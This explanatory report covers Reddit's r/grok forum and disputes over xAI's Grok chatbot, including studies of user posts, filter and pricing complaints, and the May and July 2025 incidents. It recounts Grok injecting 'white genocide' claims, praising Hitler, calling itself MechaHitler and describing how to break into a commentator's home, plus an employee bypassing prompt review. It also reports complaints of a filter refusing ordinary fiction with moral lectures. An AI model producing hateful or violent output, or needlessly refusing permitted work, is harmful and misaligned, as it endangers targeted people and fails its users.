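# r/grok, the Reddit community for xAI's Grok chatbot, and the disputes over Grok

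## The forum, the chatbot and the company behind it

r/grok is a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people talk about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions, writes code and makes pictures and short videos. It also posts in public on X, the social network that used to be Twitter and that Musk controls as well. Those public posts made it notorious in 2025: in May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, and in July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Researchers have written a fair amount about Grok and very little about r/grok, and several basic facts about the forum have no reliable source at all.

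### How a subreddit works

A subreddit is a Reddit forum devoted to one subject, with a name that begins "r/". In its site-wide rules, Reddit describes subreddits as communities that users create, run and populate. It says each community's culture is shaped by the rules its moderators enforce and by its members' votes. Volunteer moderators write each subreddit's own rules, remove posts that break them and ban repeat offenders. Reddit's paid staff mostly deal with the site-wide rules.

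Votes decide the order of the posts that moderators leave up. Anyone with an account can vote a post up or down, and Reddit's usual ranking weighs a post's score against its age. A post that collects a few hundred upvotes in its first hours will stay near the top of the page for much of the day, while one that starts with a run of downvotes sinks before most visitors see it. Posts removed by a moderator drop out of the listing whatever their score.

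When r/grok users complain about "moderation", they generally mean xAI's moderation filter, an automatic check that blocks a request to Grok or a picture it has just made. The subreddit's volunteer moderators have no role in this filter.

### What is documented about r/grok

The best evidence on the forum is *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), a Delft University of Technology study of how Reddit users react to new AI models. It uses posts from twenty subreddits between October 2022 and December 2025. Four of them concern xAI: r/grok and the smaller r/GrokAI, r/xai and r/xAI_community. These four contributed 27,815 posts, about 4% of the collection, compared with 455,045 from the two subreddits about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

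Among the four, r/grok has nearly all the activity. Rahimzadeh and colleagues sorted posts that mention a single AI system by forum. When that system came from xAI, 90.5% of the posts were on r/grok, 3.5% on r/GrokAI and 2.7% on r/ChatGPT. These shares count posts about Grok on any forum, so r/grok's total can't be calculated as 90.5% of 27,815. The same data give a rough idea of growth. The researchers found 25 usable posts that mentioned only xAI's models in the 131 days before the release of Grok 2 in August 2024, and 3,745 in the 131 days after the release of Grok 4 in July 2025.

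No reliable source gives r/grok's creation date, identifies its moderators or sets out its rules. The forum could be older than the chatbot, because Robert Heinlein coined the verb "to grok", meaning to understand something deeply, in a 1961 novel. No reliable source confirms or rules out a role for xAI in running the forum. Some companies run subreddits about their own products, so Reddit's general description of its forums as user-run doesn't show that xAI has no role.

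The forum's size is also uncertain because Reddit changed how it reports subreddit activity. In September 2025, it replaced the member count on each subreddit's page with two other figures, visitors and contributions (Tubefilter, 2025). Reddit said that subscriber totals often reflected a subreddit's age more than its current activity. That seems right, since people rarely leave a forum they have stopped reading. But member counts from before the change and visitor counts from after it measure different things, and no reliable source gives a dated figure of either kind for r/grok.

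### Grok's releases

xAI unveiled Grok in early November 2023, after what the company described as two months of training. For Fortune, Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, presented it as a challenger to ChatGPT and quoted the promise of "a bit of wit and a rebellious streak". Access was narrow at first. A small group of paying X subscribers could try it, and for most of the following year Grok remained something that people got with an X subscription.

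That changed on 6 December 2024, when xAI opened Grok to people with free X accounts, with usage limits. A separate app became available worldwide in January 2025. xAI released Grok 3 in February and Grok 4 on 9 July, one day after the MechaHitler posts.

In August 2025 xAI added Grok Imagine, which generates images and videos and has a "spicy" setting for adult content. PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) linked to early results that included photorealistic nudity, and predicted trouble. Grok was now an image and video tool as well as a chatbot, which matters for working out what its users want from it.

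xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and Grok 4.6 in August 2026. The current model, Grok 4.7, came out on 21 September 2026. Complaints about "Grok" from early 2025 and late 2026 therefore concern quite different products.

### The company's owners and names

Musk founded xAI in March 2023 with eleven researchers. In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., which runs X, and both became part of a new holding company, X.AI Holdings. From then on the same business wrote Grok's instructions and owned the network where Grok posted. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in a share deal that valued it at $250 billion and made it a subsidiary. SpaceX sold shares to the public that June.

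In July 2026 xAI became SpaceXAI. In October, after President Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, Musk agreed to a user's suggestion on X, and the company became SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. The rest of this report uses the name xAI because nearly everything written about the events of 2025 does, and two of the four subreddits still have that name.

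### The system prompt

Much of the argument about Grok concerns its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation and that shape the model's answers.

Suppose a bakery puts a chatbot on its website with the instruction "Never quote a price; send customers to the price list." A customer asks how much a rye loaf costs. The model receives the bakery's instruction followed by the customer's question, and replies with a link to the price list. The customer sees only the question and the reply. If the owner then adds just this line, "Mention the rye loaf whenever you can," the chatbot will bring up rye bread from the next conversation onwards, even with people who ask about opening hours, without anyone retraining the model.

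A company can edit a chatbot's system prompt in a minute, much faster than it can train a model, which takes weeks or months and a lot of computing power. So when a chatbot starts to behave strangely overnight, it is reasonable to suspect a changed prompt, though the company may also have swapped in a new model or changed what the chatbot finds when it searches the web.

*Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias in language models, reproduces a system prompt that xAI used for Grok 4. Most of the prompt covers routine matters, such as Grok's ability to analyse X profiles and posts, the apps that offer it, the subscriptions that include Grok 4, and the web page for questions about prices. But the last instruction tells Grok to trust its own knowledge and values and to "represent the identity you already know, not an externally-defined one", even when search results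 are about Grok. This seems meant to prevent a model from adopting the character it finds when it searches the web for its own name.

### The public account and the private app

Grok is part of X and is also available through separate apps and a website, according to *Grok*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Conversations in the app or on the website are private unless the user shares them. On X, a user can tag the @grok account in a thread, and the account replies publicly in that thread.

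*Asking Grok* (2026) dates Grok's integration into X to 7 March 2025. Subscribers had been able to chat with Grok inside X since 2023, so the date makes sense only for the public replies Grok gives when users tag it. Some of the examples in *Asking Grok* are requests for information ("Who is in this picture?"), others ask Grok to settle an argument (Messi or Ronaldo), and some users ask Grok to insult them based on their own posts. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, sampled three months of activity and found that Grok responded to 62% of requests. They estimate that millions of people use Grok on X each week.

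Because these replies are public, outsiders can collect them in bulk and check how the account behaved in a given week of 2025. *Asking Grok* uses a random sample of 452,045 replies from less than three months and matches 169,137 of them to the posts that prompted them. *@GrokSet* (2026) is a larger collection, with 182,707 conversations and almost 1.1 million posts from March to early October 2025.

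Nothing comparable exists for the app. If someone on r/grok complains that the app refused a harmless request, other readers have only that person's description and perhaps a screenshot, and they can't independently check what came before it in the conversation. They can try the same request, but a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, and xAI may have changed something in the meantime. A company can also give the account and the app different system prompts, so a fault in one may not appear in the other. The May and July 2025 incidents are so well documented largely because they involved the public account.

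### Why the forum is hard to study

Reddit posts are also public, but the first difficulty in studying r/grok is that many disappear. Rahimzadeh and colleagues began with 849,603 posts from their twenty forums and dropped about 181,000, more than a fifth, because someone had removed or deleted them. They don't give a separate figure for r/grok. Authors delete posts they regret and moderators remove posts that break the rules, so the missing posts are unlikely to resemble the rest. On a forum about a chatbot with an adult setting, they could easily include much of what people were arguing about.

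Votes also distort the picture. A complaint at the top of r/grok appealed to the people who vote there, but its rank doesn't show how many Grok users share the problem. Researchers who take every surviving post, as the Delft group did, avoid this bias, but their sample still includes only people who post on Reddit. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), who studied trust in AI across 39 subreddits for *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, caution that Reddit's users are younger and more technically engaged than the general population.

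The Delft collection also leaves out comments, where much of the discussion takes place, and its analysis uses only text, so posts that consist of a picture or a video don't count. Both omissions matter more for r/grok than for most forums. Excluding pictures and videos is a small loss on a forum about coding assistants, but it could be a big one on r/grok, whose members have had Grok Imagine since August 2025.

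Reddit also restricts copying of its posts. It sells them as training material for AI, and Tubefilter names OpenAI as a buyer, so free copies compete with something it charges for. In 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive on which researchers had relied for years, and later let it back in only to serve moderators. In August 2025 it began blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of web pages, from saving anything except Reddit's home page. Researchers have worked around these limits. Pessianzadeh and colleagues took their posts from Pushshift and a successor called Arctic Shift, and the Delft group used bulk files that volunteers share. These files preserve the text of posts but don't show what r/grok's front page looked like on a given afternoon, which a reader would need to check a claim that the forum was "in uproar" that day.

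A figure for "xAI communities" covers four subreddits, and a news story about "Grok users" may rest on posts from X, app store reviews or a handful of emails. From here on, this report therefore attributes a reaction to r/grok only where a source names that subreddit. It attributes other reactions to Reddit's Grok forums as a group or to Grok's users in general.

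## What users post about, from studies of posts and consumer complaints

The Delft study comes closest to a survey of r/grok, but it examines only how the tone and topics of Reddit posts changed when a company released a new model. r/ChatGPT and r/OpenAI supplied 68% of its 668,063 posts, so the relevant results here are those Rahimzadeh and colleagues give for xAI separately.

### How the Delft group measured opinion

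The researchers used a language model to find every mention of an AI company or product, then to classify posts about a single system as positive, neutral or negative. A post counted as positive or negative only if the user stated a view or reported a good or bad experience. Questions, jokes, shared prompts and release news were classed as neutral. For example, "Grok refused to draw my dog again, it's useless" counts as negative, but "Did the image filter change today?" counts as neutral, even if the person asking is just as annoyed.

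To check the model, three people labelled 150 posts. The model's labels matched their majority label fairly well overall, but about a third of the posts it labelled positive did not look positive to them.

Across all twenty forums, 38% of posts were negative, 20% positive and 42% neutral. We can learn almost nothing about Grok from these figures, because xAI or its models appear in only 5% of the posts that name any company or model. Even if Grok's users were far angrier or happier than ChatGPT's, the overall percentages would change by a few points at most.

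To track topics, the researchers had the model propose themes from the posts and then merged the duplicates, leaving 236 themes. They processed the posts in 365 batches and compared each post only with the themes that had come up in its own batch. This saved a lot of computing, but a post that fit a theme could go uncounted if that theme had come up only in other batches.

### What changed around Grok's releases

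For xAI, the researchers compared the 131 days before each release with the 131 days after it. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Positive share | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 25 | 213 | +6.8 | +15.0 |
| Grok 3 | 331 | 1,839 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Grok 4 | 1,676 | 3,745 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | 3,745 | 2,920 | +1.4 | −7.2 |

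Of these changes, only the rise in negative posts after Grok 3 and the fall after Grok 4.1 are statistically significant. The large apparent change for Grok 2 is based on a comparison with only 25 earlier posts. The researchers found no significant trend in opinion of xAI's models over 2025 as a whole.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues describe Grok 3's reception as divided, with praise and criticism both rising. The evidence for the rise in criticism is stronger, since the rise in positive posts could be chance. Complaints about missing or changed features rose by 9.8 points, doubts about accuracy by 7.1, and complaints about outages and limits by 4.7. However, complaints on a theme very similar to missing features, the gap between what users expected and what the model could do or would allow, fell by 10.6 points over the same period. Some of the rise in feature complaints may therefore reflect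 similar complaints being labeled differently.

Posts also became notably more personal and political with Grok 3. More people wrote about Grok as if it had moods, and posts repeatedly mentioned Musk, both as the man who had promised a "maximally truth-seeking" AI and as a political figure. The study's lightly reworded examples include "Did Grok become heavily censored today?" and "Is Grok 3 worth the price?" These date from before the end of June 2025, so arguments about filters and value for money are older than Grok Imagine.

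The flat result for Grok 4 could hide a week of anger on Reddit's Grok forums in July over the MechaHitler posts, which appeared the day before xAI released the model. The "before" period includes the white genocide replies of May, and the "after" period averages four months of posts, running into November, through the arrival of Grok Imagine and a dispute over filters. The researchers acknowledge that such long windows can smooth out short reactions.

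For Grok 4.1, the collection stops at the end of December 2025, which leaves about 45 days after the release instead of 131. Posts about Grok rose from 29 a day before the release to roughly 65 a day after it, while the negative share fell and most of the difference went to neutral posts. People may have liked the new model. It's also possible that newcomers arrived with questions and prompts to share, which would lower the negative share without resolving any complaints.

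The researchers found that 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's chatbot Claude were negative on the Claude forums, compared with 28.7% elsewhere. They were testing whether posts about a chatbot are more favorable on its own forums, and they didn't repeat the test for Grok.

### Who posts, and what seems worth posting

Nobody has surveyed r/grok's members. The best comparison is r/ChatGPT. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,154 posts by 89,346 people, an average of about one and a half posts each over three years, so most of them wrote very few of the posts. The paper cites earlier findings that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated, and calls the forum a "highly-imperfect proxy" for ChatGPT's users. r/grok might well skew further because its chatbot is smaller and more controversial, though that is a guess.

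Their most useful idea for understanding r/grok is that people post what they feel is "worth posting about", and that this changes as a product becomes familiar. Among requests for help, the share asking how to use ChatGPT fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share saying it wasn't working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. ChatGPT's audience was still growing, so a shortage of beginners doesn't explain the shift. People had formed expectations and posted when ChatGPT didn't meet them.

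How often people post about something can also be a poor guide to how often they do it. Posts about emotional attachment to ChatGPT climbed steadily from May 2024, yet Dai and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that puts companionship and social or emotional matters at only 1.9% of messages. The same gap should exist on r/grok, because a subscriber who loses a feature has more reason to post than one whose spreadsheet Grok has fixed.

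Dai and colleagues set aside fourteen topics about image and video generation to concentrate on other things. Like the Delft group, they can therefore tell us little about pictures.

### A different crowd on X

People who tag the @grok account on X, by contrast, mostly want information. Mei and colleagues sorted 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025, allowing each to fall into several categories. Users wanted information in 51% of the exchanges, a fact-check in 21.7%, and support for an argument in 18.9%. Only 12.4% involved creative requests. About 37% of the conversations were on political topics.

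*Asking Grok*, which covers the preceding spring, shows a similar pattern. Of the prompts, 36.6% asked for information and 17.8% asked Grok to verify a claim. About four in five prompts were replies in a thread, possibly one started by someone else. Of the users in the sample, 76.8% prompted Grok only once and fewer than 2% did so five or more times.

So a typical user of the public account sees a claim about, say, crime figures, asks Grok whether it's true, and doesn't come back. That person may never have opened the app, whereas someone who writes on r/grok about a subscription has a continuing relationship with the product and money at stake. Mei and colleagues also note that the public account couldn't make videos at the time and described them in words when users asked for them. The studies of X provide good evidence about Grok's part in public arguments, but very little about what r/grok's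 members want.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Consumer complaints give a closer view of the subscribers. Matt Novak, a reporter at the technology site Gizmodo, filed a freedom of information request with the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, for complaints about Grok. *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’* (Novak, 2026) reports that the agency counted 873 complaints that mention Grok and released 153 of them.

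The larger number includes people who had asked Grok whether a stranger was a scammer, some of whom lost money because of a wrong answer, so it isn't a count of unhappy customers. There's also no reason to treat the 153 as a random sample. In them, Novak found many complaints about how hard it was to cancel a subscription, anger about reduced usage, and frequent use of the phrase "bait and switch". Novak couldn't verify the stories because the agency had removed identifying details, and xAI didn't answer his questions.

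One complaint, written in May 2026 by a SuperGrok subscriber in Minnesota, mentions the subreddit. SuperGrok normally costs $30 a month, and xAI had offered three months for $30. Over the next couple of weeks, according to the subscriber, xAI cut the number of videos the plan allowed, and then the moderation filter began to block nearly every request. The subscriber reran several requests that had worked before, with the same picture and wording, and the filter blocked all of them. The subscriber then looked at Reddit and found that "the grok subreddit is full of people upset about the new moderation".

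The rerun of old requests makes this complaint better evidence than most. If the filter had only been erratic, some of them would probably have gone through, so xAI had most likely changed something. But the subscriber didn't describe the requests, so we can't tell whether they were harmless. The subscriber also mentions declining an upgrade to the $300 plan and hints that the blocks might be a punishment. That seems unlikely if so many other people had the same problem at once.

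"The grok subreddit" almost certainly means r/grok, which has nearly all the Grok discussion in the Delft data. The account is one anonymous person's impression of one visit, with no count of posts, so it supports little beyond the claim that some people on r/grok were angry about filters in May 2026.

The other complaints vary in how sympathetic they are. A New Jersey user in their twenties had been writing fiction with Grok since late December. By May, they found that it refused plots involving a kidnapping or the theft of a college fund and responded with lectures on morality. This is a strong example of a filter blocking ordinary storytelling. A Texan wanted explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) with no restrictions, but insisted they had no wish to abuse anything. A South Carolina subscriber accused xAI of false advertising because custom instructions didn't work, and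 cited Grok's own admission as proof. That is weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable about their own inner workings.

Some users accused Grok of racial bias, and one wrote that it had produced disturbing pictures without being asked, including one of a child being harmed.

### Filters, prices and limits

Arguments among Grok's users have followed changes to the product. Users complained about tighter filters in October 2025 and again in December. Free image generation ended in March 2026, and in April users found that Grok was blocking edits to pictures. In November 2026 they argued over cuts to how much subscribers could use. There is no reliable count of r/grok posts about any of these changes. The Delft data do cover the first two disputes, and the period after Grok 4.1 in which negative posts fell includes the weeks of the December dispute. This suggests that filters did not turn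 the whole forum against xAI, although the data would miss complaints made with a screenshot and no text.

Users first object that xAI can change what it sold them. The company promoted Grok as rebellious at launch and later added a "spicy" setting to Grok Imagine. People subscribed on that basis, often paying months in advance, and xAI could tighten the filter the next day. This objection has some force. Even readers who want much stricter filters can agree that a company should tell customers about a big change before it takes their money.

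The claim that the filters block harmless requests is harder to assess from outside, but it would be surprising if it were false. Suppose users ask for 1,000 picture edits and 20 of the requests are abusive. A loose filter might stop 10 of the 20 and block 5 innocent requests by mistake. A stricter one might stop 18 and block 60 innocent ones. The stricter filter prevents much more abuse, and yet more than three quarters of the people it turns away have done nothing wrong. They are also the people most likely to complain. (These numbers are invented; xAI's real error rates aren't public.)

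No reliable source records a specific explanation from xAI for each of these changes. But the filters of early 2026 came after people used Grok that winter to make sexualised images of real women and children, and xAI pledged to act. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced "undressing" images of real people. The same changes drew complaints from users on Reddit and on forums devoted to AI deepfakes. The filters therefore appear to have partly worked, and at least some of the anger came from people who could no longer make images that xAI was right to block.

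IBTimes UK reports that SpaceX told potential investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok. A company facing bills of that size also has a financial reason to accept many wrongly blocked requests. But this can't explain the October 2025 filters, which came before the scandal.

xAI probably set the limits and ended free images for ordinary business reasons. Images and especially videos take a lot of computing power, and free users pay no subscription fee. xAI would also gain if people who hit a limit bought a bigger plan. Either reason would lead to the same decision, though users tend to suspect the sales motive and defenders of the company tend to cite the costs.

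### Adult content and the traffic estimate

In June 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play chats and other sexual material (quoted in Gruber, 2026, on the blog Daring Fireball). Herald Business, a South Korean outlet, describes the two as former employees and adds that even Grok's coding model received a significant share of such requests, apparently because it was cheaper to use.

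Engadget and other outlets repeated the estimate (Bell, 2026, *The Most Popular Grok Feature Is, Apparently, Exactly What You Think*), but that doesn't make it more reliable, because it still comes from the same two people. They were in a position to know, but the quoted passage doesn't show how they arrived at the figure or what they meant by "traffic". If they meant requests, a fairly small group of users could account for "well over half" of it. For example, if one person makes forty adult clips and another asks a single question about tax, about 98% of the requests are for adult content, but they come from only half of the users.

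The estimate conflicts less with the studies of X than it appears to. SpaceX's stock market filing, as Herald Business summarises it, gave a monthly output of 10 billion images and 2 billion videos for the first quarter of 2026, but not how much of this was adult material. Mei and colleagues counted 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last week of August 2025, an unusually busy week, which would be about 30 million a month. The periods differ and one request can produce several images, but the public account is plainly a small part of what Grok does, so even a large share of political questions there would barely change the overall proportions.

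The Information's reporters also wrote that on "forums for Grok users, many of the most popular posts are porn". They didn't name a subreddit, and "forums" could include sites other than Reddit, so the sentence isn't evidence about r/grok in particular, although its size makes it the obvious candidate. If the description does apply to r/grok, the text-only Delft study would have missed many of the forum's most popular posts.

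## The May and July 2025 incidents, from published prompts and xAI's explanations

xAI first had to explain a line in Grok's system prompt in February 2025. X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on the network, looked at its reasoning, and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of doing so. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and wrote that Musk wasn't involved, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. In a post he later deleted, which the independent AI researcher Simon Willison quotes, Babuschkin added that the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He meant this as a defence, but it also means that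 one person could change what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval.

### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May 2025, the @grok account began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that white farmers there are the targets of an organised killing campaign. One user who asked about the baseball pitcher Max Scherzer's pay got a paragraph on farm murders. The replies stopped after several hours, and many were deleted.

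xAI responded late on Thursday. In the statement, which Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes at length, the company wrote that an "unauthorized modification" to the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had got round xAI's code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers.

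xAI didn't name the person or publish the altered prompt. Grok did offer users a version of it. According to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Grok wrote that it had instructions to accept the narrative as real and to bring it into replies even when the question was unrelated. Chatbots often invent this sort of thing, and the Scherzer reply fits only half of it. The reply was certainly unrelated to the question, but it called the claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had dismissed it as imagined.

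A changed prompt is still the most likely cause, because Grok's fixation came and went within a day. Off-topic replies alone wouldn't prove it, since they can have other causes. In 2024 Anthropic amplified its chatbot Claude's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge to make a demonstration version that kept bringing up the bridge, but that method takes slow, careful work. Two computer scientists who spoke to the news site 404 Media also suspected the prompt.

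The motive for the modification is less clear. The day before, Musk had shared a video of white crosses that supposedly stood for murdered white farmers, and Grok had told users that the crosses commemorate farmers of any race. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suggests that Musk, or staff hoping to please him, made the modification in response to Grok's correction, but acknowledges that it has no proof.

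Grok also wrote in mid-May that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) noted that xAI didn't clarify whether this came from the same change. The prompts that xAI published on 16 May suggest another cause. The one for the @grok account, copied in *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) on the Chinese developer site Volcengine, told the model to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". A model that applied this literally to a well-established death toll could easily produce such an answer. If so, the fault was in an instruction that xAI had approved.

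### July: from an "improved" Grok to MechaHitler

In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans tended to be deadlier than violence by the left. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix the chatbot. On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including a claim that second-hand smoke isn't real.

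On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The next day, a user replying to a post about films becoming hard to enjoy "once you know" asked Grok, "Once I know what?" Grok cited anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity in Hollywood. Another user asked whether a particular group was responsible, and Grok pointed to Jewish studio executives. By 6 July, xAI's published prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, "as long as they are well substantiated".

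The worst posts came on 8 July. A troll account named Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok linked the surname to "anti-white" activism and used an antisemitic catchphrase. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler, and later described rounding people up and putting them in camps. It also called itself MechaHitler. In other threads, it told users how to break into the home of Will Stancil, a left-wing political commentator, and hurt him.

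xAI disabled the account at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. At around the same time, Grok posted that the earlier replies were an error from "an earlier model iteration". About an hour later the account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". As Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*, reports, this statement also mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". The same day, users noticed that the "politically incorrect" line had gone from the published prompt.

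Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI published its full account late on 11 July US time, which most sources date to 12 July, and apologized for "horrific behavior". *Groks instructies*, a page on a Dutch personal site, reproduces the technical part. xAI wrote that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code "upstream" of the @grok account had mistakenly added a set of old instructions to its prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. The company said it had since deleted them, replayed the threads that had gone wrong and added checks before release.

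xAI now described the fault as independent of the underlying model. That sits awkwardly with the posts of 8 July, which had blamed an older model and promised better training. The company may simply not have known the cause yet, and Grok itself may have written the first of those posts.

### How three instructions could lead to the posts

xAI ran ablations, tests that remove one component to see whether a behaviour disappears, and reported that three of the added instructions were responsible. The first was that Grok tells it like it is and isn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third was to reply "just like a human", keep things engaging and avoid repeating what was already in the post.

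Suppose football fans are mocking a goalkeeper who has let in four goals, and one of them tags @grok to ask what it thinks. With a neutral prompt, Grok might give the goalkeeper's save percentage. With the three instructions, it joins the mockery, even if that might cause offence, and has to add a new joke because it can't reuse the old ones. Most people would find this harmless, and a tester who tried only threads like this would probably approve the prompt.

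The same instructions work very differently in a thread full of hints about Jewish surnames. The hints set the tone for Grok to match, and the instruction about causing offence weakens the usual restraint on offensive replies. The ban on repetition could make the reply worse, because one way to continue without repeating a hint is to spell out what it means. Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread, so the next time someone tags the account, Grok has a more extreme tone to match.

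xAI's own description covers much of this. The company wrote that the instructions made Grok put earlier posts in a thread ahead of refusing "unsavory requests", and that they reinforced hate speech already there. It didn't explain what the ban on repetition contributed, so that step is an inference. But the record fits. According to Know Your Meme's *MechaHitler (Grok)*, most of the MechaHitler replies came under a user's joke that Musk had "made MechaHitler", so the name was already in the thread. Most requests in the *Asking Grok* sample also came within threads, so most users were giving Grok a tone to copy.

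xAI's ablations are weaker evidence than they sound. If the posts stop when xAI removes an instruction, that instruction mattered in that prompt and with that model, but the same words might not make another company's chatbot praise Hitler. xAI also didn't say how many threads it tested or how often each version of the prompt led to such posts.

### What outsiders could check

The instructions xAI blamed were not the ones people had been reading on GitHub.

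| Instruction | Where the public could see it | Did xAI blame it? |
|---|---|---|
| Make "politically incorrect" claims if well substantiated | GitHub, until 8 July; later in Grok 4's prompt | No |
| Be "extremely skeptical" of mainstream authority and media | May prompts; July explanation | No |
| Avoid stating the obvious | May prompts; July explanation | No |
| Don't be afraid to offend politically correct people | July explanation only | Yes |
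| Reflect the tone of the post | July explanation only | Yes |
| Reply like a human and don't repeat the post | July explanation only | Yes |

The public line, which concerns claims and requires evidence for them, is milder than the one about causing offence, which sets an attitude without conditions. On 10 July Willison guessed that the public prompt was at fault. Two days later he pointed out that the text xAI now blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. @grok had therefore run for 16 hours on instructions the public couldn't see, less than two months after xAI promised to publish its prompts. xAI was updating GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to automate the process.

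xAI evidently didn't think the public line was dangerous, because it put the line in Grok 4's prompt, as MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports. Grok 4 was a different model, though, so this tells us little about what the line did to Grok 3.

The May prompts give xAI's explanation some support. The line about being extremely sceptical appears word for word in both the May prompt for @grok and the July list. The line about avoiding the obvious comes from the May prompt for a button that explains posts. We would expect these matches if old instructions had come back by accident, although someone could also have assembled the list from old instructions. xAI is the only source for the time of the update, the route it took and the results of the ablations.

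Outsiders can test the published prompts. New York Times reporters gave Grok successive versions of them and asked it 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The published changes did affect Grok's politics, but such a test can't reproduce what hidden prompts did on 8 July.

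*Don't Change My View* describes a way to detect hidden changes to a chatbot. An outsider asks the chatbot the same questions many times on two dates, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the averages. Shuffling the answers between the two dates shows how big a gap chance alone would produce. In a trial with Grok 4's real prompt and a version altered to favour a conservative Christian outlook, the test was right in all 50 comparisons. But the trial used only one altered version, and even typing errors in a prompt can trigger the test. Someone who had been collecting @grok's answers before 7 July might have detected the update overnight, but would still have had to work out what had changed.

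### Competing explanations

A faulty prompt that xAI soon corrected explains the worst posts well. They started abruptly, and the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally throughout, according to the blogger TheZvi in *No, Grok, No*. This suggests a problem with the public account rather than the model. But xAI's explanation covers only 16 hours, and the Hollywood reply came two days before that period. The reply also came a day before the date usually given for the "politically incorrect" line, though xAI may have used that line before adding it to GitHub. The obvious possible cause of the reply is the unspecified improvement Musk announced on 4 July, which xAI's explanation doesn't mention.

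Some people doubted that a prompt could do this. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that "other models can't be pushed into racism" by a small change to the system prompt. TheZvi was confident that the public line wouldn't have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Both wrote before xAI disclosed the longer list, so their objection is strongest against the public line. It still has some force against the list, because a well-trained model should refuse to praise Hitler even when told to be blunt and match the tone.

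The claim that users baited Grok is partly true. A troll account started the Steinberg thread, and people were plainly competing to get the most shocking screenshot. Baiting can matter even if it is rare. *Asking Grok* classed only 0.4% of requests in the spring as harassment, but at that rate, a week as busy as the last one of August 2025 would include about 28,000 such requests. Yet people had been trying to provoke Grok for months, so baiting can't explain why it worked so well on 8 July. The question "Once I know what?" was also not much of a provocation.

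Training is harder to rule out. Grok learned partly from X posts, and Musk had asked for "politically incorrect" material 17 days before the incident. TheZvi thought fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) was the most likely cause, with the prompt changes contributing. He raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in others. But the private version behaved normally, which is evidence against a newly damaged model if both versions used the same one. There is also no evidence that xAI had trained Grok on the June submissions by then. Training probably made Grok 3 so easy to influence that the prompt could push it as far as it did that Tuesday.

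The best-supported explanation is repeated careless changes, which is compatible with xAI's account of the prompt. In February an employee acting alone changed the prompt, in May someone bypassed the review, and in July an update added instructions nobody had meant to use. The May safeguards don't seem to have helped much in July. xAI wrote that its staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, so they left the account running for at least three hours afterwards.

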